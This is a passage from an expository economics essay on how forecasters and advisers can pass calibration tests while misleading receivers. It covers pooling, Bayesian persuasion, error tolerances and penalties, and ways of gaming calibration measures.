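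Sobel separates lying from deception, which he defines by its effect on the receiver's beliefs. Roughly, a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver closer to the truth, so telling part of the truth is deceptive when she could credibly have told all of it. By this standard the 60/40 sender deceives a trusting receiver every time, because he would have believed her honest forecast too. Sobel also considers a more lenient standard, which compares the receiver's beliefs before and after the message. If the receiver started at 50%, two thirds of the sender's announcements move him towards her honest forecast and one third move him away from it, so she still deceives him in a third of cases.

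Deception doesn't always harm the receiver. The buyers at 0.10 and 0.90 would act the same way whichever forecasts they heard, while the buyer at 0.60 loses his whole gain. Sobel points out that under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, a practice is deceptive only if it materially affects the consumer, though leaving out information can count as deception.

The second meaning of "60%" is the one that matters to someone deciding about today's case, and the pooled forecast is false under that meaning. Not all pooling is dishonest. A weather forecaster who rounds 58% and 62% to 60% is also pooling, but her audience knows that she rounds and loses little by it. If the adviser told her clients that "60%" covers two good cases for every bad one, she would no longer be deceiving them, but they would probably ask which kind today's case was.

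## Which passing forecasts pay the sender most

The 60/40 forecasts eliminate the buyer's gain of 0.10 per period, but the adviser earns nothing extra. She says "60%" in half of all periods and makes sales in half of all periods, the same share as if she were honest. To profit from pooling, she has to choose which cases to merge and in what proportions.

### What each forecast earns

The sender's indirect utility from a forecast is the payoff she expects if the receiver believes it and takes the action that is best for him. For a yes-or-no event and a forecast f:

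indirect utility = f × (her payoff if the event happens) + (1 − f) × (her payoff if it doesn't)

Both payoffs are calculated assuming that the receiver takes his best action for the forecast f. The adviser earns her commission whether or not the asset pays, so her indirect utility is 1 for any forecast of at least 60% and 0 for any lower one.

Suppose she announces one number in some periods and another number in the rest. Her average earnings then lie on the straight line joining those two points on the graph, directly above her average forecast. Calibration fixes her average forecast at 50%, so she wants the two points whose line is highest at 50%.

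We can find them by drawing the concave envelope of the graph, which is the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top. We draw it only from 20% to 80%, because she can't regularly announce anything beyond her most extreme honest forecasts. The string rises in a straight line from 0 at 20% to 1 at 60%, then stays level. At 50% its height is:

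(0.5 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.75

This is her persuasion value, the most she can earn on average from calibrated forecasts. Honest forecasts earn her 0.50. The sloping part of the string runs from 20% to 60%, so she should announce those two numbers.

### The adviser's best forecasts

To sell as often as possible, the adviser says "60%" in every 80% case and in a fraction x of the 20% cases. She stays calibrated if the average honest forecast behind "60%" is 60%:

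(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5x × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.5x) = 0.6

0.4 + 0.1x = 0.3 + 0.3x

x = 0.5

So she tosses a coin in each 20% case, saying "60%" on heads and "20%" on tails. Over 1,000 periods, her record should look roughly like this:

| Announcement | 80% cases | 20% cases | Times the asset pays | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 500 | 250 | 400 + 50 = 450 | 450/750 = 60% |
| 20% | 0 | 250 | 50 | 50/250 = 20% |

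The buyer makes 750 purchases at 0.60 each, spending 450 and getting 450 back. With honest advice he would make 500 purchases and gain 100. The 250 extra purchases are all in 20% cases and lose him 0.40 each, or 100 in total.

Here is how the adviser's options compare, per period:

| Forecasts she announces | Adviser's commission | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% or 40%, equally often | 0.50 | 0 |
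| 80% or 20% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 70% or 20% (70% in three fifths of periods) | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 60% or 20% (60% in three quarters of periods) | 0.75 | 0 |

The sender's best forecasts leave the buyer indifferent between buying and not buying when he hears "60%", and the solution assumes that he then buys. Jain and Perchet make the same assumption in general, settling every tie in the sender's favour. The assumption makes little difference here, because if the buyer insisted on a small expected profit, she could say "61%" instead and still sell in 73% of periods, leaving him an average gain of less than 0.01.

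The price matters much more. At a price c between 0.50 and 0.80, her persuasion value is 0.3/(c − 0.2), which falls from 1 to 0.50 as the price rises. At a price of 0.80, the buyer buys only when he hears 80%, so she can't do better than forecasting honestly. At a price of 0.40, he would buy without advice, and she does best by saying "50%" every time. He still gains 0.10 per period, but honest forecasts would double that because he wouldn't buy when he heard 20%.

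### Persuasion with commitment

The envelope method comes from a branch of economics unrelated to calibration tests. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far one person can influence another who reasons perfectly and knows she is being influenced. (They credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler with very similar mathematics.) Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

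An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can double that by choosing a less thorough one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge considers each of those 60 equally likely to be guilty or innocent and convicts them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

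The adviser's best forecasts have the same structure. Just as the judge never acquits a guilty defendant, the adviser never says "20%" in an 80% case. For every two 80% cases in which she says "60%", she can also say it in one 20% case and make another sale without failing the test. The buyer is indifferent when he buys, as the judge is when she convicts. If he expected a profit at "60%", the adviser could add more 20% cases, lowering the forecast to match, until the profit was gone.

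This works only if the prosecutor can commit herself. She must choose the investigation in advance, let the judge see the choice, and report the result even when it hurts her case. Otherwise she would report evidence of guilt every time, and the judge would ignore her. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several settings in which something like commitment exists. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, for example, and leading medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. An adviser who privately tosses a coin in bad cases has made no such commitment, and her client could not check whether she kept one.

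### More than two kinds of case

With only two honest forecasts, the envelope gives the sender's exact maximum payoff, because she can produce any set of forecasts that stays between those two and has the right average. With three or more, the envelope may be higher than any payoff she can achieve.

Suppose the honest forecast is 80% in 10% of cases, 50% in 80% of cases, and 20% in the remaining 10%. The average is still 50% and the range is the same, so the envelope still gives 0.75. To earn that much, the adviser would have to forecast 20% in a quarter of all cases, but the honest forecast is that low in only a tenth of them.

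A seller on commission can solve this by hand. She puts her best cases into the group she recommends, then adds the next best until the average falls to the buyer's threshold. Out of 100 cases, she takes all ten of the 80% cases and adds twenty of the 50% cases:

(10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.6

She sells in 30% of periods. This is three times as often as with honest forecasts, but well short of 75%.

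We can use prices to confirm that no passing forecasts do better than 30%. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) develops this method for persuasion problems in general. We give forecasts up to 50% a price of zero and add 0.1 for every percentage point above that, so 60% has a price of 1 and 80% a price of 3. Each forecast's price is then at least what it earns the sender. Because the price line bends only upwards, a pooled forecast's price is never more than the average price of the cases it combines. Her average earnings therefore can't exceed the average price of her honest forecasts, which is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30.

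### A calibration test in place of commitment

A sender in the adviser's situation can sell nothing without commitment or a track record. Guo and Shmaya give the standard argument. If some announcement led the buyer to buy, the adviser would make it every time. The buyer would then learn nothing from it, and with only the overall chance of 50% to go on, he would not pay 0.60.

Jain and Perchet prove in their Theorem 1 that if the events come from a stationary and ergodic process, an informed sender facing a calibration test has a maximum long-run average payoff equal to her persuasion value. This is the most she could get if she could commit to a forecasting rule in advance. In their model, the receiver tests the sender's whole record before each period, and the sender incurs a penalty for every period in which she fails. The test's tolerance shrinks to zero as the record grows, but slowly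 enough that a sender who follows a fixed calibrated rule rarely fails.

The proof has to show that the sender can reach the persuasion value and that she can't exceed it. She can reach it by applying the solution to the one-off problem in every period. For the adviser, this means tossing her coin whenever the honest forecast is 20%. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, like any other contraction produced this way.

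A forecaster who always passes the test can't earn more than the persuasion value, because her forecasts must be a mean-preserving contraction of the honest ones and the persuasion value is the most that any such contraction earns. But she might fail on purpose. While the receiver is ignoring her, she could repair her record by saying "60%" only when the true chance is 80%. The surplus of good outcomes would then let her say "60%" in bad cases once he is listening again. Jain and Perchet show that her gain from this is at most proportional to how often she fails, and they assume a penalty for failing that is large enough to outweigh it.

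These results hold in the long run, but on a short record the coin-toss rule can look less well calibrated than honest forecasting. The asset's good and bad cases come in runs, so the mix of cases the adviser labels "60%" drifts. After 1,000 periods, the observed frequency for "60%" has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for an honest adviser's "80%". The misleading adviser can avoid this by keeping count instead of tossing a coin, labeling a 20% case "60%" only when she has two unused 80% cases to offset it. Her standard error then falls to about 1.5 points, so her record would tend to look slightly better calibrated than the honest one.

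### A platform that profits from vagueness

Jain and Perchet apply the theorem to a financial platform that forecasts whether a market will be in a high or a low state. The state has a 95% chance of staying the same from one day to the next, so the platform's honest forecast of the high state is always 95% or 5%. The platform earns no commission, and its payoff has two parts, one for user engagement and one for reputation.

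The engagement part comes from users doing their own research. A user who hears a forecast keeps investigating on the platform until he is 95% sure one way or the other. A forecast of 95% leaves him nothing to do, while one of 50% keeps him there longest. For a forecast f between 5% and 95%, the engagement payoff is:

k₁ × [L(0.95) − L(f)], where L(q) = (2q − 1) × ln(q / (1 − q))

The reputation payoff is k₂ × (f − 0.5)², which rewards forecasts for being far from 50%. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the weight of each part. Jain and Perchet report that for suitable weights the platform does best by announcing 85% and 15%. They don't give the weights, but this is the best choice if k₂ is about 12.8 times k₁. With k₁ = 1, the payoffs per day are:

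| Forecasts | Engagement | Reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 5% (honest) | 0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 85% or 15% | 1.44 | 1.57 | 3.00 |
| Always 50% | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |

To stay calibrated, the platform announces 85% in eight ninths of the 95% cases and one ninth of the 5% cases, so the average probability is (8 × 0.95 + 0.05)/9 = 0.85. It announces 15% in the rest. The user ends up as confident as an honest forecast would have made him, but it takes him time to reach that confidence.

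At these weights, the platform would earn even more, 3.20 a day, by announcing 100% and 0%, but those forecasts are more extreme than its honest ones and would fail the test.

### When honesty or silence pays best

The shape of the indirect utility determines how much a sender wants to reveal. If it is convex (its graph bends upwards), she does better on average with two separate forecasts than with one halfway between them, so she should report honestly rather than pool. If it is concave, she does better with the middle forecast, so she should pool everything and always announce the overall average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove both results for persuasion in general.

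The platform's payoff combines a convex reputation part, which would lead to honest forecasts on its own, and a concave engagement part, which would lead to a constant forecast of 50%. When k₂ is less than 8 times k₁, the platform reveals nothing. When k₂ is more than about 28 times k₁, it forecasts honestly. In between, its forecasts are partly informative and move towards 95% and 5% as reputation gains weight.

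A sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants always has a convex indirect utility, because better information never hurts someone who chooses his best action. A sender on commission usually has a non-convex one, which jumps at the forecast where the receiver changes his mind. She profits by giving as many cases as she can a forecast just above that point.

### Receivers who don't take forecasts at face value

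Jain and Perchet assume a trusting receiver. The usual alternative is a receiver who starts with a prior view of the process, works out the sender's strategy and updates his beliefs accordingly, but they argue that this takes too much reasoning to be realistic. Many clients are closer to the trusting receiver, though some know exactly how their adviser earns her money.

Knowing how the adviser mixes cases doesn't by itself protect the buyer. Suppose he has worked out that "60%" covers two 80% cases for every 20% case. He still expects to break even when he hears "60%", so he may as well buy, just as the judge convicts. But he needs a reason to believe that the adviser won't include more bad cases today. In Guo and Shmaya's model, the penalty for miscalibration gives him that reason. If the penalty is high enough, some equilibrium gives the adviser essentially her full commitment payoff, even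 though the buyer reasons correctly throughout.

A public track record may not give him as good a reason. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a seller who faces a new customer each period. Every customer sees all the seller's past claims and all the reviews, and draws correct inferences from them. A third of the goods are high quality, and a customer buys if the chance of high quality is at least a half. If the seller could commit to a rule for recommending goods, she would recommend every good item and half of the bad ones, and would sell two thirds of the time.

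If the seller can't commit to a strategy, customers punish her by ignoring her for a while after a bad review. They believe a recommendation only if she loses at least as much from being ignored as she gains from selling a bad item. Selling bad items therefore gains her nothing overall, and even with perfectly accurate reviews she averages one third, the same as if she were honest. Best and Quigley prove that a patient seller can match her commitment payoff only if reviews are perfectly accurate and her best strategy never requires her to randomise.

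The adviser fails both conditions. She has to randomise in 20% cases, and outcomes are a noisy guide to what she knew, since even an 80% case fails to pay a fifth of the time. We can apply Best and Quigley's calculation to a version of the asset in which good and bad cases arrive independently. She must lose 1 on average when she recommends a 20% case. Such cases fail 80% of the time, so she must lose 1.25 for each failure. Her 80% cases fail 20% of the time, so she loses 0.25 on average for each honest recommendation. She makes one in half of all periods and earns 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is half her persuasion value and less than a trusted honest adviser would earn.

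The seller does much better if customers see less of her record. Best and Quigley propose an intermediary that tests her record at long intervals, without customers knowing when the next test is due, and publishes only a good or bad rating. Customers can then judge only her average reliability, so she can recommend some bad items without being punished. Her payoff comes arbitrarily close to what she would get with commitment. The 2024 *Journal of Political Economy* version of *Persuasion for the long run* extends this result to any form of communication that the sender prefers to talking without a record. A receiver who checks only whether an adviser has passed a calibration test is in much the same position as these customers. A simple pass mark may therefore suit a persuasive adviser better than a detailed public record, at least if her clients would use the detail.

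Some evidence about summary statistics comes from US brokerages, which an industry body required in 2002 to disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. Best and Quigley cite studies which found that "buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42%, and that prices responded more strongly to the ones that remained. They consider this broadly in line with their model. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes for brokers at the time.

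### Evidence instead of a track record

A sender who can prove what she found may not need commitment or a record. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) considers a company that runs studies in private and shows only the results it likes. The company can't fake a result, but outsiders don't know how many studies it was able to run. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer adopts it if it has at least a 75% chance of being good. With commitment, the company would get the customer to adopt the product two thirds of the time.

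The company can do equally well without commitment by repeating the same study as often as it can and publishing one favourable result if it gets any. Customers allow for the hidden failures, so the study has to be more convincing than if none were hidden. If there is a 50% chance after each study that the company can't run another, a favourable result taken alone must imply an 83% chance that the product is good. Customers mark this down to 75% and adopt the product.

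This result depends on what customers believe when they see something unexpected. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, under which the sender is sure to earn her commitment payoff unless it exceeds her full-disclosure payoff and the receiver is also seriously unsure how many studies she could run. The adviser would earn 0.75 with commitment and 0.50 with full disclosure, so if she relied on selected evidence, she could lose part of the difference because of customers' doubts about what she had left out.

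### Senders who can afford to fail

Theorem 1 also requires a penalty for failing the calibration test. An adviser who plans to retire next year, or who can reopen under a new name, may prefer to announce 80% every time and collect commissions until her clients notice. An adviser who depends on long-standing clients has more reason to stay calibrated, which makes the 60% and 20% forecasts more attractive to her than always announcing 80%. Those forecasts would still earn her 50% more than honest ones.

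## Setting the tolerance and the penalty

A receiver who runs a calibration test has to decide how much error to accept and how heavily to penalize a forecaster who exceeds it. He can't insist on zero error, because even an honest forecaster's record will be slightly off by chance. But a dishonest forecaster can use the same allowance to misreport on purpose.

### What a tolerance is worth to the adviser

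Suppose the buyer accepts a calibration error of up to e. As before, the adviser says "60%" in every 80% case and in a fraction x of the 20% cases, and "20%" in the rest. Her "20%" forecasts are accurate, so all her error comes from "60%". She announces it in a share 0.5 + 0.5x of periods, and the asset pays after it in a share 0.4 + 0.1x of periods. Her calibration error is therefore:

0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5x) − (0.4 + 0.1x) = 0.2x − 0.1

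If she uses the whole tolerance, this equals e, so x = 0.5 + 5e. The share of periods in which she makes a sale is then:

0.5 + 0.5x = 0.75 + 2.5e

Each additional 20% case she labels "60%" adds 0.4 to her total error, so one unit of error corresponds to 1/0.4 = 2.5 extra sales.

| Tolerance e | Share of periods with a sale | Asset pays after "60%" | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 60.0% | 0 |
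| 0.02 | 80% | 57.5% | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 87.5% | 54.3% | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 50.0% | −0.10 |

The buyer loses exactly e per period, because he pays 0.60 each time he hears "60%" and the calibration error measures how far his receipts fall short of that. As we saw earlier, his regret can't exceed the calibration error, and with this adviser the two are equal. Here a tolerance of 0.1 lets her say "60%" every time about an asset that pays half the time, so the buyer would do better to ignore her.

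The price argument from the previous section shows that no other strategy earns her more. We give forecasts up to 20% a price of zero and add 0.025 for every percentage point above that, so 60% has a price of 1 and 80% a price of 1.5. No forecast earns her more than its price, and pooling can't raise the average price above that of her honest forecasts, which is 0.75. Misstating a group's frequency by one percentage point raises its price by at most 0.025, so an average error of e, as a fraction, adds at most 2.5e to the average price.

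How low the buyer can set e depends on the length of the record. An adviser who honestly announces 80% and 20% will stay within a tolerance of about 0.9/√n on 95% of records of n periods. If the buyer sets his tolerance there, a dishonest adviser who watches her own record and stays just inside it can do roughly this well:

| Periods on record | Tolerance that 95% of honest records meet | Dishonest adviser's share of periods with a sale |
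|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.089 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 77% |

With a short record, he must either reject many honest advisers or tolerate a lot of exaggeration. A longer record eases this trade-off, but her sales never fall below 75%, because she can reach that figure just by pooling.

### How a sender spends an error budget

In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study the same problem for any number of actions and kinds of case. Their receiver takes forecasts at face value as long as the sender's expected calibration error stays within a fixed budget. Their main result about the shape of the sender's forecasts applies when her payoff depends only on what the receiver does.

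Such a sender always has an optimal set of forecasts in which the highest are too high, the lowest are too low, and those in between are perfectly calibrated. Any of these three groups may be empty. The adviser, for instance, has no reason to understate anything, and only her "60%" is miscalibrated.

The pattern arises because a forecaster can move forecasts towards each other by pooling cases, without using any of her error budget. Suppose one group of cases has a true frequency of 30%, an equally large group has 70%, and she would like to announce 40% and 60%. Misstating both by 10 points would use up 0.1 of her budget. But if she swaps a quarter of the cases between the groups, 40% and 60% become the true frequencies. She should therefore use the budget only to push forecasts outwards, which pooling can't do. So if a forecaster's low numbers are too high and her high numbers too low, she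 probably isn't exploiting the tolerance, or at least not skilfully.

If she exaggerates at both ends, the last unit of error must earn her the same amount at each end, or she would shift some of the error budget from one to the other. Feng and Tang show that the payoffs from all her overstated forecasts lie on one straight line, and those from her understated forecasts lie on another with the opposite slope. For the adviser, that slope is the 2.5 in the formula above.

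Feng and Tang suggest that their theorem may help explain why neural networks are often overconfident at both extremes, if we treat the loss function used in training as the sender's payoff. The resemblance is weak evidence because training losses normally depend on what happened, while the theorem assumes a payoff that doesn't. Feng and Tang acknowledge that their assumption may not cover every loss function.

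The sender constructs her forecasts in two steps. First she pools cases into groups and reports each group's true frequency as its forecast, which is perfectly calibrated. Then she distorts the forecasts for some groups, keeping the average size of the changes within the tolerance.

With a budget of 0.05 and 1,000 periods, the adviser would pool all 500 of the 80% cases with 375 of the 20% cases and announce "60%" for the whole group. The asset pays in about 400 + 75 = 475 of those 875 periods, so the calibrated forecast would be 54.3%. A 60% rate would mean 525 payments, about 50 more than occur, and dividing 50 by the 1,000 periods gives an error of 0.05.

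The second step depends only on the group's frequency, so she doesn't need to look at the individual cases again. This makes her problem a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Feng and Tang also give an efficient algorithm that finds her best forecasts exactly, even when there are many kinds of case.

### When a looser test helps the receiver

The buyer in the asset example loses from every increase in the tolerance, but Feng and Tang give an example in which a receiver can gain. The event has a 10% chance in a quarter of cases, an 85% chance in half of them, and is certain in the remaining quarter (the exact figures differ very slightly). The receiver has four actions, and the sender's payoff depends on which one her forecast leads him to take:

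| Forecast | Receiver's action | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Practically 0% | Bets against the event | 5 |
| Up to 90% | Plays safe | 0 |
| From 90% to just under 100% | Makes a moderate bet on the event | 1 |
| 100% | Makes an all-out bet on the event | 2 |

The all-out bet pays the receiver very well if the event happens and ruins him if it doesn't. With no error budget, the sender says "90%" for both the certain cases and the 85% cases, which is accurate for the two groups combined. The receiver never learns which cases are certain, and on average he gains nothing.

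With a budget of 0.025, she uses all of it to announce practically 0% in the 10% cases. Her payoff rises from 0.75 to 2, and the receiver loses 0.25. With a budget of 0.05, she can also say "90%" in the 85% cases without mixing in any certain ones, so she can announce the certain cases as 100%. Her payoff rises to 2.25 and his to about 2.2. Above 0.05, she starts saying "100%" in cases that aren't certain, and he faces ruin.

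The example shows that a stricter test isn't always better for the receiver, but he would be unwise to rely on a looser one to help him. With a budget of 0.05, the sender could get the same payoff of 2.25 by keeping the pool and announcing a third of it as "100%". That would also use up the budget exactly, but it would hurt him badly. He therefore gains only if she chooses the option that is better for him, even though both give her the same payoff. To find the right budget, he would also need to know a great deal about her payoffs and her cases, and if he knew that much, he might not need the test.

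### Charging for each unit of error

A receiver may be able to charge for calibration error instead of capping it. Suppose the adviser pays λ for each unit of error, and her buyer still trusts her. If she labels one more 20% case "60%", she earns a commission of 1 and pays 0.4λ. When λ is below 2.5, she says "60%" every time and pays the charge. When it is above 2.5, she goes back to her calibrated 60% and 20% forecasts and pays nothing.

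Guo and Shmaya replace the trusting buyer with one who reasons about the sender's strategy, although he sees only her message. Their penalty represents the damage that false claims do to her reputation. With no penalty, her messages are what economists call cheap talk, and she sells nothing, as in the previous section. With a small penalty, she can sell something, but she has to convince him that she has no incentive to include extra bad products.

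In the main example, a platform promotes products to customers and earns 1 per sale. Out of every 80 products, 30 are good, 40 are poor and 10 are terrible. After paying, the customer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a poor one and loses 2 on a terrible one. If the platform could commit to a rule, it would recommend the 30 good products together with 30 poor ones and truthfully describe the group as half good and half poor. The customer would break even, so he would be willing to buy all 60.

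The penalty is λ for each product that would have to change category to make the platform's description true. Suppose the platform adds one more poor product and one terrible one to the group. The group now has 30 good products, 31 poor and 1 terrible, but the description implies 31 good and 31 poor. One product would have to change category, so each of the two extra recommendations adds 0.5λ to the penalty.

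The platform can raise the penalty for cheating by recommending a different group, with all 30 good products, 10 poor ones and all 10 terrible ones. The customer still breaks even, and only poor products remain outside. If the platform adds five of them, the group has 30 good, 15 poor and 10 terrible products, when it should have 33, 11 and 11. Four products are then out of place, so the penalty for the five extra recommendations is 0.8λ each. The penalty is higher because the two groups now differ more, so moving a product across distorts the description more.

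The customer provides the rest of the deterrent by following the recommendation only some of the time. If he buys with a probability of no more than 0.8λ, an extra recommendation earns the platform no more than it costs. These are the platform's best results:

| Charge λ | Products recommended | Customer buys | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None he believes | Never | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40% of the time | 20 |
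| 1 | 50 | 80% of the time | 40 |
| 1.25 | 50 | Always | 50 |
| 2 or more | 60 | Always | 60 |

Between 1.25 and 2, the platform shifts gradually from the first kind of group to the second. Guo and Shmaya see the same use of extreme claims in Airbnb's "superhost" label, which requires hosts to cancel less than 1% of bookings. This standard is so strict that two recent cancellations are enough to make customers suspicious.

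As the charge rises, the platform's sales go from zero to their maximum, but the customer's average gain is zero in every row of the table. If the platform told him everything, he would buy only the 30 good products and gain 30. A harsh penalty for miscalibration makes the sender's words trustworthy, but it doesn't make her disclose everything she knows. It gives her the same power as a binding commitment, and she uses that power to pool good products with bad ones.

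Guo and Shmaya show that the customer can't expect a different equilibrium that is better for him when the penalty is high and rises in proportion to the error. If he assumes that the platform won't choose a strategy when another would leave it better off whatever he does, he can rule out miscalibrated strategies and take each message at face value. The platform can predict this, so it uses the calibrated strategy that earns it the most.

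Even the smallest errors must also carry a meaningful penalty. Guo and Shmaya consider a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler distance, which is almost zero when the announced chance is very close to the true one. In a simpler market, a quarter of products are good and customers buy if the chance is at least 50%. The platform recommends a group that is 50% good, but it has to overstate this, announcing 82% when λ is 1 and 59% when λ is 5. If it announced 50%, it could add a few bad products to the group with almost no penalty, so nobody would believe it. Guo and Shmaya point out that Redfin's "hot" label overstated too, though other explanations would fit that record equally well.

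### A penalty for failing the test

Jain and Perchet penalise the sender by an amount c for every period in which she fails the test. They prove their main theorem for c > (1 + √2)L, where L limits how steeply the sender's attainable payoff can change with the underlying probabilities. In the adviser's example, her attainable payoff rises by 2.5 commissions per unit of probability. If we take that slope as L, the theorem requires a penalty of about six commissions for each failed period.

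A penalty of this size rules out failing on purpose to repair a record while the receiver isn't listening. It doesn't discourage pooling.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Each time the adviser says "60%" in an 80% case while the buyer ignores her, she builds up a surplus of 0.2, enough to cover half of a later sale in a 20% case. But she gives up a whole sale to build that surplus, so failing the test on purpose doesn't benefit her even if c is zero. The penalty matters more for a sender who still does well when the receiver ignores her.

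### Charging for departures from belief

To get full disclosure, we have to penalise something else. Suppose the adviser pays k times the distance between each announcement and her honest forecast, and the buyer trusts her. If she says "60%" in a 20% case, she pays 0.4k to earn 1. The critical rate is 2.5 again, but the result above it is very different:

| Charge above 2.5 on | Forecasts | Share of periods with a sale | Buyer's average gain |
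|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 60% or 20%, pooled | 75% | 0 |
| Distance from honest forecast | 80% or 20%, honest | 50% | 0.10 |

She can't avoid the second charge by pooling, because good cases no longer offset bad ones.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses this kind of penalty when the receiver also reasons about the sender's motives. The sender knows a value between 0 and 1, wants the receiver to think it is higher, and faces a larger penalty the further her claim is from the truth. Almost every sender exaggerates, although the receiver allows for it and isn't systematically fooled. If one sender told the truth, the receiver would discount her claim too and conclude that the value was lower than it is.

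Senders with low values make distinct claims, so the receiver can infer the true value from each claim. Those with the highest values run out of room to exaggerate, so they all make the highest claim. Some senders do this however large the penalty is, but claims approach the truth as the penalty grows without limit. Kartik extends his main results to senders who can make vague statements or stay silent without penalty.

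The bunching disappears if there is no upper limit on the value. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show that the sender can then reveal everything in inflated language. A sophisticated receiver decodes it, but a credulous one is misled. Suppose an analyst knows that a stock is worth 100, wants investors to value it at 105 on average, and faces an audience in which one investor in four is credulous. In their equilibrium she says 120. The credulous investors believe her, the others work out that the stock is worth 100, and the average is 105. A simple check of past claims against outcomes would expose inflation of this kind, so a calibration test protects credulous receivers where it is most needed, even though it can't stop pooling. (Probabilities do have an upper limit, so Kartik's bunching result is closer to the forecaster's situation.)

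Penalizing lies requires someone to know what the sender believed. Kartik mentions random audits, the effort of falsifying documents and people's dislike of lying as possible deterrents. An auditor who could read the adviser's research notes might catch a 20% case labelled "60%". If he checked one period in twenty, the fine would have to exceed 20 commissions to deter her. A buyer who has only her forecasts and the outcomes can't impose such a fine, because an asset that fails to pay after "60%" looks the same whether she believed 80% or 20%.

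## Choosing an error measure that does not reward misreporting

So far the adviser has misreported because she earns a commission on sales. If we took away the commission and judged her only by her calibration error, she might still misreport, because under the usual formula she can often get a lower error by reporting forecasts she doesn't believe. This affects anyone who hires, ranks or pays forecasters by their calibration.

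### Precise forecasts get worse scores

In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), a forecaster assesses a batch of independent cases whose true probabilities range evenly from 1/3 to 2/3, and she knows each probability exactly. If she reports them honestly, she almost never repeats a number, so every group holds a single case. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 100%, which differs from her forecast by at least 1/3. The average gap stays at about 0.48 however long the record is.

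If she says "50%" for every case instead, they all fall into one group. The observed frequency differs from 50% only by chance, and her error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of cases, from about 0.04 after 100 cases to 0.004 after 10,000. Even if she says "55%" every time, which is miscalibrated, her expected error is only about 0.06 after 100 cases.

Rounding the forecasts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) describes a version in which the honest forecaster does repeat her numbers. Suppose the chance of rain is 10% on each of the first 100 days, 20% on each of the next 100, and so on up to 100%. After 1,000 days, honest forecasts have an expected error of about 0.030, while saying "55%" every day gives about 0.010.

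The merged forecasts score better because random gaps between forecasts and outcomes partly cancel within a group but not between groups. Hartline and colleagues prove that under the standard calibration measures, a forecaster never increases her error by replacing all her forecasts with their average, whatever the outcomes.

Dawid remarked on forecasters who "cheat", and in 1985 Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that scoring calibration over a short record tempts forecasters to hedge. A forecaster can forecast the predictable frequency of a broad class of cases, even when she has better evidence about the case in front of her.

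### Repairing a record

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making her next forecast has another way to lower her error. In an example based on one by Qiao and Valiant, the chance of rain is 50% on each of the first 100 days. It never rains on the next 100 days and always rains on the last 100. The forecaster knows these chances in advance.

Suppose it rains on 56 of the first 100 days. An honest forecaster says "50%" on those days, then "0%" for 100 days and "100%" for 100 days. Her only error comes from the first block. A strategic forecaster also says "50%" for the first 100 days, but she keeps saying it on the first 12 dry days:

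| Forecaster | Days with "50%" | Rain on those days | Observed frequency | Calibration error over 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 56 | 56% | 0.02 |
| Strategic | 112 | 56 | 50% | 0 |

If it had rained on only 44 of the first 100 days, she would have waited for the wet block and said "50%" on 12 days when she was certain of rain. Either way, she ends with zero error. The honest forecaster ends with zero error only if it rains on exactly 50 of the first 100 days, which has an 8% chance.

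The repair hurts the receiver. If each event were a payment of 1 from the asset, and the asset were priced at 0.60, a buyer who heard "50%" before 12 certain payments would decline to buy and miss a gain of 0.40 each time, or 4.80 in total.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the forecaster uses outcomes she can foresee to disguise errors she has already made. A forecaster can do something similar without foreseeing anything. Suppose rain has been too rare on her "40%" days and too common on her "60%" days. She tosses a coin to decide which number to announce next. If it stays dry, "40%" adds 0.4 to her total error and "60%" subtracts 0.6. If it rains, "40%" subtracts 0.6 and "60%" adds 0.4. Either way, her total error falls by 0.1 on average.

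Qiao and Valiant were studying how much error an opponent who chooses the outcomes can force on any forecaster, rather than honesty, and these tricks made that harder to work out. So they had the opponent choose later outcomes that made past errors difficult to repair. For example, if it has rained too often on the "50%" days, the opponent raises the chance of rain to 75%, so that saying "50%" again would probably make the error worse. A receiver can't do this because he doesn't control the weather, but he can choose how to measure the error.

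### What a better measure has to do

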